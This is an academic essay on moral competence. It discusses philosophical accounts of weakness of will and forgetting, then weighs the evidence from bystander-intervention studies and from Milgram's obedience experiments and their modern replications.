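The man on the beach seems to show weakness of will, since he acts against his own judgement although he is able to follow it. In *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977), the philosopher Gary Watson doubted that we can tell such a person apart from someone acting under compulsion. He imagined a woman who takes another drink although it will leave her unfit to meet some of her obligations. She may be reckless and think the drink is worth it. If she is weak or compulsive, she thinks she shouldn't have it but drinks it anyway.

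The usual distinction is that the weak drinker could have resisted and the compulsive one could not. Watson asks why the weak drinker did not resist if she could have. If she chose not to make the effort, she seems to have decided that resisting was not worth it, which makes her look reckless rather than weak. If she misjudged how much effort it would take, her failure was a mistake and not weakness. If she tried and her effort was not enough, it is hard to see how she was any more able to resist than the compulsive drinker.

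Watson concluded that a weak drinker gives in to a desire that a person with normal self-control would resist, while a compulsive drinker's desire would defeat even normal self-control. On his account, the two do not differ in what they could do at the time. We blame the weak drinker because we think she should have developed or kept normal self-control.

Michael Smith replied in *Rational Capacities* (2003) that the weak drinker has the capacity she needs but fails to exercise it. He compares her to someone who fails to think of the answer to a question although he was capable of it. This person had the capacity because something about how his mind works would have led him to the answer in a whole range of similar situations, such as if the questioner had worded the question slightly differently or asked a similar one. Likewise, the weak drinker would have put down the glass if she had been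 a little less tired, if the bottle had been in another room or if someone had mentioned the next morning. The compulsive drinker would have drunk in nearly all of these situations. Smith's account also covers the reckless drinker, who judges wrongly but has the capacity to judge better.

Watson could still ask why the weak drinker failed that evening if she had the capacity to resist. Smith can answer that having a capacity does not guarantee using it, just as a good golfer can miss an easy putt. That seems right about general ability, but it does not settle whether she could have resisted with everything about that evening held fixed.

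Watson's and Smith's accounts differ on what weakness of will shows about competence. Watson treats it as a shortage of normal self-control, so it counts against a person's capacity to act on moral reasons, whereas Smith allows that the capacity may be intact. Smith's account fits a single lapse better, because one bad evening is poor evidence of a shortage. But if the woman gives in on most evenings, there are fewer similar situations in which she would have resisted, so on Smith's own account she has less of the capacity.

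### Forgetting and inattention

Some people fail without being tempted. In *Accounting for Failure*, Clarke considers people who fail to do something that is easy for them and that they want to do. Ann is driving an unfamiliar route. She is sober, within the speed limit and watching the road, but she has just solved a work problem that had bothered her for days, and she doesn't see a stop sign. She hits another car and kills a passenger. In a case Clarke takes from Watson, a father means to drop his baby at a child-care centre on a hot morning. The baby has only just started there and is asleep in the back, so he follows his usual route to work and leaves her in the car.

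Ann fails to notice, and the father fails to carry out his plan. Neither prefers what happened, and Clarke stipulates that neither cares too little about other people. Both are also competent, since Ann can see stop signs and the father can remember his child, and they do such things reliably enough to take them for granted. The philosopher Joseph Raz calls the range of activities a person can do this reliably their "domain of secure competence".

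Clarke's more controversial claim is that Ann and the father are morally to blame. Many philosophers hold that people are blameworthy only when they act from ill will or care too little about what matters. Clarke thinks people can also be blameworthy when they wrong someone by failing to use capacities they have, if nothing excuses the failure. Severe stress or fatigue may be at least a partial excuse, because it can mask those capacities. "I forgot" is not an excuse, though it may rule out malice.

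Matthew Talbert suggests that we blame people who fail to act despite caring enough by mistake, because when we see serious harm we tend to assume that someone cared too little. Clarke answers with three studies by Samuel Murray and colleagues, who asked people about a man who forgets to do something he promised. When the man cared a great deal about his promise, participants recognized this but generally still rated his fault and blame well above the middle of a seven-point scale. They therefore probably didn't blame him only because they misread his attitude, though this doesn't prove that they were right to blame him.

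A harder objection is that forgetting is only a glitch, like dropping a vase. Clarke agrees that a careful person who drops a vase is not morally to blame. He thinks the father is different because his failure involves his will: he had a plan but did not turn it into an intention to stop at the centre when the time came. The difference is small, since the person holding the vase also fails to carry out an intention, and neither chose the moment when things went wrong. Someone who rejects Clarke's view of blame can still accept that the father kept his general ability and that it failed on this one morning.

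### Meaning well and handling it badly

It would be different if the father kept forgetting. In *Moral Incompetence*, Morton (2006) writes about decent people who repeatedly go wrong in the same kind of moral situation. Ruth, a professor, has to tell Sam, a graduate student, that he has passed his oral exam but that most of the examiners don't think he is suited to research. She tells him almost at once. When he looks upset, she praises his intelligence, offers to support him if he applies to law school, and leaves to teach a class. Sam falls into a dangerous depression.

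Morton asks us to assume that Sam needed to know and that Ruth had a duty to thim as kindly as she could. She understood this and meant to do it. Anyone might misjudge one such conversation, but Ruth does so repeatedly, particularly when she has an official responsibility. She is so sure of her good intentions that she doesn't notice the results, so she never thinks of talking to colleagues who know the student better, or asking him about his plans, before giving him the bad news.

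Other people lack other skills. George promises a friend to recommend him as the best candidate for a job, then promises much the same to a friend of a rival candidate. He is generous, but he doesn't notice in time that his promises conflict. Teresa withdraws from a promotion because a colleague badly wants it, although she may have children to support and no second chance. Morton thinks this too can be a moral mistake, because her own life is one of those she ought to care about.

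Morton thinks moral skill depends on combining several abilities, not on having a special moral faculty. He compares it to riding a unicycle, which takes some workable combination of balance, timing, coordination and strength. People with good balance may still fall off, and some people with only average balance suddenly get the knack. Similarly, someone may be able to imagine other people's feelings, understand principles and predict outcomes, such as how a committee will vote, and still be bad at combining these abilities when a moral problem calls for all of them.

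Morton argues that moral ambition can make this worse, because confident and principled people take on problems beyond their skill. The Roman senator Cato refused concessions to Pompey and denied Julius Caesar a triumph. By standing on principle at the wrong moments, he helped unite the enemies of the Republic he was defending. Woodrow Wilson would not compromise with the Senate over the League of Nations, and the United States never joined. Morton admits that historians might read both men differently. Wilson is a doubtful example of a good man who lacked only skill, because Washington became racially segregated by law during his presidency, as Morton mentions.

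Morton thinks Ruth lacks a skill rather than a virtue such as tact or humility, because virtues are mainly a matter of wanting the right things, and she already wants them. We would suggest that she learn more about her limitations, not that she change her aims in life. But Morton doesn't think it matters much whether we call the missing skill a virtue, and he allows that knowing the limits of one's own judgement may be a higher-order virtue.

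Ruth lacks part of moral competence. She can recognise moral reasons and is motivated by them, but in one kind of situation she cannot reliably do what they require. Her failures therefore differ from Ann's failure at the stop sign, which was an exception to a record of adequate driving. Most of Ruth's competence is still intact. Even if she is the wrong person to give a student bad news, she may be fair in her marking, honest about her research and brave in front of the dean.

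## Why do people pass by strangers who need help?

The woman who walked past the man in the doorway is invented, but in December 1970 the psychologists Darley and Batson put forty real people in a similar position. Their study, *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), took its idea from the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past a man whom robbers have left half dead, and a Samaritan stops to look after him. Darley and Batson noted that the Samaritan, whom most readers judge to be the better man, may also have been less busy.

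### Hurry

The participants were students at Princeton Theological Seminary, who thought they were taking part in a study of careers. About half read the parable itself, and the rest read a short passage on jobs for seminary graduates. Each then had to walk to the building next door to record a talk about what he had read. As each student left, an assistant told him that he was already late, that the people next door were ready for him, or that he had a few minutes to spare. The route went through an alley where a man sat slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed. As the student passed, the man coughed twice and groaned.

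Among the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered some kind of help, even if they only mentioned the man to somebody in the next building. Among those the assistant had sent straight over, 45 per cent helped, and among those who were late, 10 per cent did.

These percentages come from very few people. Darley and Batson do not report the size of each group, but their percentages and averages imply that 5 of 8 unhurried students helped, 10 of 22 in the middle group and 1 of 10 who were late. (A mistake in the random assignment put too many students in the middle group.) The statistical tests support the claim that hurry reduced helping, but the famous 10 per cent figure is very imprecise because it is based on only ten students. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 to about 45 per cent.

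It is hard to say how well the result has held up. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, a list of replications from a network that promotes reproducible research, has no entry for it. But the list covers only 64 studies from that decade, so other researchers may well have repeated the experiment.

Of the students who had read the parable of the Good Samaritan before their talk, 53 per cent helped the man, against 29 per cent of those who had read about jobs. This difference was not statistically significant, and Darley and Batson wrote that thinking about the parable did not increase helping. That conclusion is too firm, because with forty students a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. Still, having the parable fresh in mind did not guarantee that students would act on it, since several on their way to speak about it stepped over the man to get past.

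Interviews afterwards suggested two ways that hurry had kept students from helping. Almost all the hurried students mentioned the man and said that, on reflection, he might have needed help, but often they had not realised this as they passed him, a failure of what Rest called sensitivity. Others arrived looking anxious and seem to have decided not to stop. They were hurrying because the experimenter was relying on them, so stopping for one person meant letting down another. Darley and Batson thought this conflict, rather than callousness, could explain why these students kept going.

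The scores give a rough idea of how common each kind of failure was. A student scored 0 for not noticing that the man might need help, 1 for noticing but doing nothing, and 2 to 5 for increasing amounts of help. The ten hurried students averaged 0.7, for a total of seven points, and the one who helped earned between two and five of those. So between two and five of the other nine noticed that the man might need help and walked on, and the remaining four to seven did not notice.

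The scores partly depend on what the students said later, and someone who has just walked past a sick man has a motive for saying they hadn't realised he needed help. But if the scores are roughly right, hurry masked some students' ability to recognise need and gave others a competing reason to keep going. The woman on her way to the meeting is more like the anxious students, since she had to tell herself that the man was only asleep.

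The sixteen who helped did not all help well. The man told anyone who asked that he had taken a pill and only needed to rest. Some students still would not leave him alone. They wanted to take him for coffee, or to tell him about the strength to be found in Christ, while he grew panicky because the next participant was due. Darley and Batson first called this kind of help rigid, then decided it was safer to call it different. Like Ruth with her graduate student, these helpers meant well but were not very good at taking in what the other person was telling them.

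### A coin in a telephone

In an experiment that the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin published in 1972, some people at a public telephone found a dime in the coin return and others did not, and then a stranger dropped an armful of papers. According to *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975), 88 per cent of those who found a dime helped, compared with 4 per cent of those who did not. Philosophers have discussed the experiment so much because finding a coin gives nobody a reason to help a stranger, whereas being late gives a student at least some reason to keep walking.

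If that result is sound, it is more disturbing than the one about hurry. The students who were late could have given a reason that mattered, but nobody would give the lack of a coin in the telephone as a reason for not helping. But leaving a stranger to pick up his own papers is hardly a serious moral failure. Helping is a small kindness, which a person may reasonably do when she is cheerful and not bother with when she isn't.

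There are also reasons to doubt the 1972 result. A gap of 84 percentage points is very large for such a small cause. Levin and Isen's follow-up, *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* (1975), tested who would post an apparently lost letter left by the telephone. Weyant and Clark repeated the letter experiment in *Dimes and Helping* (1976) and found that people who had found a dime posted it no more often than people who had not. Because they tested the letter and not the dropped papers, their finding does not directly refute the 1972 figures, but it does make it risky to base any general claim about morality on the dime experiments.

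### Other people listening

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese outside her home in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had watched without calling the police. Commentators blamed apathy and the dehumanising effect of city life. Later research has undermined the story, and Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect* explains that it is unclear whether any neighbours heard her cries and failed to call for help. But the experiments that the story inspired do not depend on its being true.

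In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) suspected that witnesses to an emergency sometimes do nothing partly because there are other witnesses. They recruited 72 students at New York University to discuss personal problems over an intercom, each in a separate room. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned, with embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, begged for help, said that he was going to die, choked and went quiet. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the others were doing. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and tell someone.

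| Other people who the student thought were listening | Students | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure. Of those who thought four others were also listening, 62 per cent did. More time would probably not have changed this, since nobody who failed to report it within three minutes did so later.

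Darley and Latané called their explanation *diffusion of responsibility*. If I am the only person who can hear someone choking, whether he gets help depends entirely on me, and I will bear all the blame if he does not. If five of us can hear him, each of us may feel only a share of the responsibility and expect only a share of the blame. I may also suppose that somebody else has already gone for help, so my going too would be pointless or might even get in the way.

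The students who stayed in their rooms seemed upset rather than indifferent, if anything more upset than those who had reported the seizure. When the experimenter came in to end the session, many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students were still undecided about whether to help, torn between the shame of leaving him to suffer and the fear of overreacting, making fools of themselves and spoiling the experiment.

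If this is right, the students recognised a moral reason and felt its force, but neither acted on it nor rejected it. Their failure resembles that of the employee who went to report bullying and talked about the holiday rota instead. It isn't quite weakness of will, which requires a judgement about what is best.

The students also misjudged the cause of their own behaviour. Those in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected what they did, although the figures show that it had a large effect. Chomsky's warning that speakers may misreport their own linguistic competence seems to apply to moral performance too.

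Some details fit the theory less neatly. In one version, the other listener said he was an undergraduate preparing for medical school and occasionally worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five participants in that version reported the seizure before the voice cut out, though one might expect them to leave the matter to him. With so few people, this may be chance. More awkwardly, 20 of the 65 students who filled in a checklist afterwards ticked "I thought it must be some sort of fake". But the experimenters had already revealed the deception, so it would have been tempting to claim to have seen through it, and the students' nervousness during the experiment suggests that most of them believed the seizure was real.

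### Other people in view

People may also fail to act when they can see others doing nothing. In another of Latané and Darley's experiments, smoke came into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. An online textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, reports that when participants sat in groups of three, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups, even though it eventually filled the room. Only one in ten participants reported the smoke when they sat with people who were secretly working for the researchers and ignored it. *The Smoke-Filled Room*, a blog post by Alex (2008), quotes a description of the other nine coughing, rubbing their eyes and opening the window while they went on with their questionnaires.

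These nine had noticed the smoke, but each could see that nobody else looked worried and may have taken this as a sign that there was nothing to worry about. A whole group can make this mistake even when everyone is privately uneasy, because people often try to look calm while they work out what is going on, and each is then reassured by the others' calm. Embarrassment makes this worse, because anyone who runs out shouting "fire" will be mortified if the smoke turns out to come from the heating.

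Latané and Darley combined these influences in a sequence of steps. According to EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology*, a bystander must notice what is happening, interpret it as an emergency, accept responsibility for acting, decide how to help and then do it. This resembles Rest's scheme, except that taking responsibility is a separate step. A bystander may know that somebody ought to call an ambulance but not think that it is up to him to do it.

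A situational factor can interfere at more than one of these steps. A Macmillan textbook presents the seminary experiment as an example of failing to notice. That fits some of the students, but others arrived upset because they had noticed and kept going. Similarly, the presence of other bystanders may make an emergency seem minor, or it may make an obviously serious emergency seem like someone else's job. Someone who wanted to improve people's conduct would need to know which step was affected. Telling a crowd that the man on the ground is having a heart attack addresses the ambiguity, while pointing at one person and asking her to call an ambulance addresses the diffusion of responsibility.

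### How large the effect is

In 1981 Latané and Steve Nida reviewed 56 comparisons between people alone and people in groups. Barleben and O'Mahony report that people helped more often when alone in 48 of them, and that about 75 per cent of people helped when alone, compared with less than 53 per cent in groups. The drop in the seizure experiment, from 85 to 31 per cent, was therefore much larger than usual.

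Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If half of all people would help in some emergency when alone, an effect of this size would reduce that to roughly a little over a third. That drop matters a good deal to anyone who needs help, but many people still help when others are present, and many would not have helped even if alone.

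The bystander effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise these faster and more clearly as real emergencies, and that this alarms them into helping. Other bystanders can also be an advantage, because they might back up anyone who steps in. The effect was also smaller when the bystanders were all men, when they were not strangers, and when they were ordinary participants instead of actors the researchers had told to do nothing.

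In an earlier experiment by Fischer's group, described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man start to get violent with a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of those sitting alone went to help her, but only 6 per cent of those sitting with another person did. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent. The greater danger hardly changed how often people helped when alone, but it almost removed the effect of having company. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in groups just don't care, because someone who didn't care would have even less reason to confront the larger man.

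Whether people help also depends on who the person in need and the other bystanders are. Barleben and O'Mahony describe a study by Mark Levine and colleagues in which Manchester United supporters, after writing about their love of the team, saw a jogger fall over. They were more likely to help him if he wore a United shirt than if he wore a plain shirt or one from Liverpool, a rival club. When the researchers had supporters think of themselves as football fans in general, they helped a man in a Liverpool shirt as readily as one in a United shirt, but were much less likely to help a man in a plain shirt. In later research by Levine and Simon Crowther, women who watched footage of a man attacking a woman said they would be more likely to intervene if they were among other women, and less likely if they were among men.

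The football result is stronger evidence against the supporters' moral competence than the effect of hurry is against the seminary students'. The students had some reason to keep walking, and the man's need was easy to miss. The supporters could see that someone had fallen, but they were more likely to help if they regarded him as one of their own. Still, a few minutes of writing changed whom they regarded that way, which would be surprising if they were unable to respond to the needs of Liverpool fans.

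Failing to step in is not always a moral failure, either. The feminist psychologist Cherry, whose criticisms Barleben and O'Mahony summarise, objects that researchers have treated it as one. A bystander may fear for her own safety, distrust the police or have been through violence herself. This objection is weak when helping means reporting a seizure to someone down the corridor, which involves almost no effort or risk, but much stronger when it means getting between a violent man and the person he is attacking.

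### The chance that somebody helps

All these figures concern the chance that a particular bystander helps. The person in trouble is more interested in whether anybody will. If n bystanders each have a probability P of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

The chance that at least one bystander helps is one minus the chance that all of them fail to help. In the seizure experiment, a lone listener had an 85 per cent chance of reporting the seizure before the voice cut out. With two listeners, each had a 62 per cent chance, so the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.38², or about 86 per cent. With five, each had a 31 per cent chance, which gives 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent. The victim would have been about equally likely to get help in all three cases, because the extra listeners made up for each one's lower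 chance of acting.

The man having the seizure might have had to wait longer for help when more people were listening. Darley and Latané note that 45 seconds into the seizure, about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, but nobody who believed four others were listening had done so.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is reasonable for students in separate rooms but not for people who can watch one another. In the smoke experiment, groups of three reported the smoke only about 38 per cent of the time, well below the rate at which people usually help when alone. If each person's calm reassures the others, they are likely to all fail to act, and adding more people may not make a response more likely.

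Evidence from real streets is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9 per cent of the conflicts, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help the victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and between three and four intervened. The rate of intervention did not differ detectably between the three cities, although people feel much less safe in central Cape Town.

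A high rate of this kind is possible even if each bystander is unlikely to help. If 16 people each had only a 14 per cent chance of stepping in, and decided independently, somebody would step in in about 91 per cent of cases. Judging by the average number who intervened, the real chance for each person was higher, at nearly one in four. Each additional bystander also multiplied the odds of an intervention by about 1.1, so it took around seven more people to double them.

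Philpot and colleagues counted fairly modest acts, such as a calming gesture with an open hand, which may have raised their figure. But the footage had no sound, so they missed everyone who only shouted at the men to stop. Earlier studies found much lower rates, including about 11 per cent in one set of official case files and 26 to 40 per cent in observations of bar fights. Philpot and colleagues think these methods miss a lot of what happens in a chaotic fight. This is plausible, since few police reports would mention a friend who put a hand on someone's shoulder.

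The footage does not refute the bystander effect, because it includes no comparison with people who were alone. It also covers only one kind of emergency, mostly in areas full of bars and restaurants. Two people about to fight outside a bar are hard to misread, but a man slumped in a doorway may be ill, drunk or asleep. The figure of nine in ten is therefore weak evidence about cases like that of the man the woman passed on her way to the meeting.

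### What one observation can show

The experiments are good evidence about causes because chance decided who was in a hurry or who heard four other voices, so the groups should have contained, on average, the same mixture of kind and unkind people. If far fewer people helped in one group, and the difference is too large to be due to luck, the situation caused it. Personality questionnaires predicted very little about who would help in either the seminary or the seizure experiment, and this result has contributed to a long debate about character traits.

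We cannot tell from the experiments how any particular participant would have behaved on another day. Suppose that 63 per cent of students really do help when they have time and 10 per cent when they are late. The students might all be alike, each stopping about six times in ten when they have time and one time in ten when they are late. Or ten students in every hundred might always stop, 37 never, and the other 53 only when they have time. The man in the doorway would get help equally often on average in either case, and observing each student once would give the same percentages.

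The difference matters for judging moral competence. In our 200 imagined situations, we counted how often one woman would help someone who was ill, whereas Darley and Batson observed each student once and counted how many helped. If the students are all alike, each has an ability to help that is unreliable even in good conditions and almost always fails when they are in a hurry. If they fall into three kinds, some are very dependable, and others may have little ability to respond to strangers.

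To find out, researchers would have to observe the same people repeatedly, with and without time to spare. This is difficult when the experiment depends on deception. Darley and Batson had to exclude four students who became suspicious the first time, and very few of the others would have been fooled if the scene had been staged again.

The experiments show that hurry makes people more likely to walk past, so a late student's failure to help is weaker evidence against him than if he had had time to spare. It is still some evidence, since one student who was just as late did help. Neither hurry nor a crowd can explain why three of the eight students with time to spare also offered the man no help.

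## Why do people harm others when an authority tells them to?

The seminary students who left the man in the doorway only had to keep walking. In experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, an experimenter told ordinary people to press a series of switches that they believed gave electric shocks to a man in the next room. Many of them did, although nobody threatened them. Their behavior is harder to explain as a competent person's temporary lapse, and psychologists still disagree about why it happened.

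### The procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version of the experiment. Forty men between 20 and 50, among them postal clerks, teachers and engineers, came to Yale University for what they thought was a study of memory. Each met a stern experimenter in a grey coat and a likeable man who posed as another volunteer but worked for Milgram. The volunteer and this man drew slips of paper to decide who would be the "teacher" and who the "learner". Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the real volunteer always got that role.

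In the next room, the learner sat strapped into a chair with an electrode on his wrist. The volunteer then sat down at a shock generator with 30 switches, which rose from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The volunteer received a real 45-volt shock so that he would know what one felt like. His job was to test the learner's memory of word pairs and give him a shock for every wrong answer, announcing the voltage and moving up one switch each time. The learner received no shocks and followed a script with about three wrong answers for every right one.

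In this version the learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the volunteer to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts and made no sound after that.

Whenever a volunteer balked, the experimenter used up to four "prods", moving to the next only if the previous one failed. The first was "Please continue" or "Please go on", the second was "The experiment requires that you continue", the third was "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and the fourth was "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the volunteer still refused, the session ended.

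Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 men (65 per cent) went to 450. Fourteen psychology students had predicted, on average, that about 1 per cent would. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered. One observer described a businessman who came in smiling and within 20 minutes was close to collapse. He had plainly noticed that something was wrong, because he pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", but he carried on to the end.

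### What raised and lowered the rate

Milgram eventually ran 23 versions. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined the 21 in which complying meant going to 450 volts, and found that 43.6 per cent of the 740 participants went to 450 volts. A rate of 65 per cent comes from the version with the pounding on the wall, and 62.5 per cent from the next version, in which the volunteer could hear the learner cry out. Writers often quote one of these two rates as the result of the whole project.

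| Version | What was different | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | The learner only pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Voice feedback | The learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Proximity | The learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Touch | The volunteer holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| No experimenter | The experimenter leaves and gives a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
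| Rebelling peers | Two other "teachers" defy the experimenter | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Intimate relationships | The learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Free choice of shock | The volunteer decides how strong each shock is | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Someone else at the switch | The volunteer only reads out the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Bridgeport | A dingy office with no visible link to Yale | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |

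The version in which volunteers chose the shock level themselves is the most useful for judging their moral competence. Only one man in forty gave the highest shock. So a desire to hurt somebody explains almost none of the volunteers' behaviour, and most people could respond to the learner's pain when nobody was directing them to ignore it. They also responded more when he was closer, although his pain was no greater and being told that he was in agony behind a wall should have been reason enough to stop.

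The rebelling peers were actors who refused to go on, and nearly all the volunteers followed them. Their refusal made it easier to act, whereas other people's calm had made it harder in the smoke-filled room. The volunteers could already recognise that they should stop, but most seem to have needed others to stop with them.

*Meta-Milgram* found no detectable effect of the setting once it took the other differences into account, although textbooks often treat Bridgeport as evidence that Yale's prestige kept people obedient. The matching version at Yale, in which the learner mentioned heart trouble, had an obedience rate of 65 per cent. When Milgram repeated that version with different actors, the rate was 50 per cent, so changing the actors lowered it almost as much as leaving the university did.

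We should not treat any of these percentages as a measure of how obedient people are in general. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists came to describe human nature so bleakly, cites historical work suggesting that Milgram kept adjusting his procedure until it produced high compliance. Comparisons between versions of the experiment are more informative than any single rate, though even these comparisons usually rest on groups of 20 or 40 people.

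### Would people still do it?

Nobody could now repeat the full procedure ethically. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, therefore stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first protests aloud in the version he copied. Of Milgram's participants who went past that point, 79 per cent continued to the end, so Burger could estimate what his own 70 participants would have done. Their rate of obedience was only slightly lower than in the 1960s. The estimate assumes that people who pass 150 volts today are as likely to continue as people were then, which nobody has been able to check.

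Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues obtained even higher rates of obedience in 2015, but with weaker shocks, according to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) ended the experiment at the tenth switch, as Burger had. In the usual procedure, 36 of 40 participants reached that switch, compared with 31 of 40 when participants had first spent time teaching the learner the material. That difference could easily be chance, but the experimenter also had to prod participants significantly more often if they had taught the learner. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes another replication, in which people obeyed a woman as readily as a man.

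On a French television game show with a similar setup, 80 per cent of contestants gave the maximum shock, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*. Milgram's results therefore seem unlikely to have depended on something peculiar to Connecticut in 1961.

### Did the volunteers believe it?

If the volunteers guessed that the shocks were fake, continuing was not a moral failure. The Psychologist reports that Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to interviews recorded right after 91 of the sessions and found that most participants doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. But an article in Scientific American describes a reanalysis of Milgram's data in which participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real. The article also raises the question of why people would have been so upset by shocks they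 knew to be fake.

These findings may be less opposed than they look, because someone can believe that a shock hurts badly and still doubt that it does lasting damage. If volunteers asked, the experimenter told them that the shocks could be painful but would do no lasting damage. In the first version of the experiment, volunteers rated the pain of the last few shocks at an average of 13.42 on a scale up to 14. Some of the doubt may also have been an excuse, since volunteers who had gone up to 450 volts had a strong motive to say that they never thought the other man was in danger.

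If most volunteers thought they were causing severe pain but no injury, they still acted wrongly, though less wrongly than if they had been willing to kill a man. Some others probably saw through the deception, and their behaviour is not evidence for or against their moral competence.

### Obedience, small steps and embarrassment

Milgram proposed that people can enter an *agentic state*, in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. On this account, the businessman knew that the learner was suffering but felt that the experimenter was responsible. He would still have had his moral competence, but the experimenter's authority would have masked it until he went home.

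Milgram's theory explains why so few people continued when the experimenter left the room, but it fits less well with how participants divided responsibility afterwards. As Grzyb and Dolinski acknowledge, fully obedient participants assigned the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they assigned themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski defend Milgram by noting that people may feel more responsible after the session than during it. That is possible, but it makes the theory difficult to test. The volunteers also did not behave much like instruments. Mad in America describes Hollander's study of 117 session transcripts, in which even many of those who complied had first resisted in various ways.

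Another explanation is that the volunteers committed themselves gradually. The first shock was very mild, and each one after it was only 15 volts stronger. A man who had just given 285 volts couldn't easily object to 300 without admitting that he should have stopped earlier. In the first version of the experiment, all 14 men who refused gave their last shock between 300 and 375 volts, and nine of them stopped just after one of the two times the learner pounded on the wall. None of the 26 who went past 375 stopped at any of the five remaining switches. Once the learner had gone quiet, nothing made one shock seem different from the one before, though perhaps everyone inclined to refuse had already left.

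If this is right, many volunteers would have refused to give 450 volts had the experimenter asked for it at the start. They could recognise a serious wrong when it was presented all at once, but did not refuse when they reached it in small steps. Many serious wrongs, from frauds to massacres, come about gradually, so this is a real gap in moral competence, even if a common one.

Embarrassment probably played a part too. Milgram noticed that volunteers were afraid of seeming arrogant or rude if they refused the experimenter to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a comparison of his versions in which about 11 per cent of people went to the end when they could stop without a direct clash, and about 55 per cent when they could not. If so, the businessman judged correctly and wanted to stop but could not bring himself to say so firmly enough, like the employee who went to report bullying and ended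 up discussing the holiday rota.

### Belief in the project

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think the volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the scientific project he represented, rather than out of obedience in the usual sense. They call this *engaged followership*. When a version of the experiment made volunteers identify with the learner instead, they were more likely to stop.

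This gives a quite different picture of the businessman's competence. He was responding to what looked like a moral reason, since helping science is usually good, but he gave it far too much weight. This was an error of judgement that telling him to stand up to authority would not have corrected. He would have needed to see that the project did not justify what he was doing to the man in the next room.

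Haslam, Reicher and others asked social psychologists and students to rate how much each version of Milgram's experiment would lead people to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. The ratings predicted how many volunteers had given every shock. But the social psychologists probably knew Milgram's results already. Grzyb and Dolinski also point out that in one well-known version, the social psychologists thought people would identify more with the learner, yet nearly two-thirds of the volunteers gave every shock.

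Grzyb and Dolinski also cite research in which people obeyed just as much when the experimenter presented the study as a commercial marketing test. Probably few people believe in market research strongly enough to torture a stranger for it. Le and Caspar, in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, ordered participants to give real, mildly painful shocks to another person. Those who identified more with the experimenter refused about as often as those who identified less. This is a weaker test than Milgram's, because people have less reason to refuse to give mild shocks, but since the shocks were real, it avoids the problem of whether participants believed in them.

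### The fourth prod

Only the last of the four prods is plainly an order. If the volunteers continued because they were disposed to obey orders, that prod should have worked best. Haslam, Reicher and Birney report in *Nothing by mere authority* that in Burger's replication 64 per cent of participants continued after the first prod, 46 per cent after the second, 10 per cent after the third and none after the fourth. Milgram's archive contains no record of the fourth prod working either. One of his volunteers replied to it, "Yes I do have a choice", and refused to continue.

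The order of the prods complicates this apparently strong evidence against blind obedience, as Haslam and colleagues recognise. Anyone who heard the fourth prod had already resisted the first three. If embarrassment kept people giving shocks, it was also much weaker by then, because the confrontation they dreaded was already happening.

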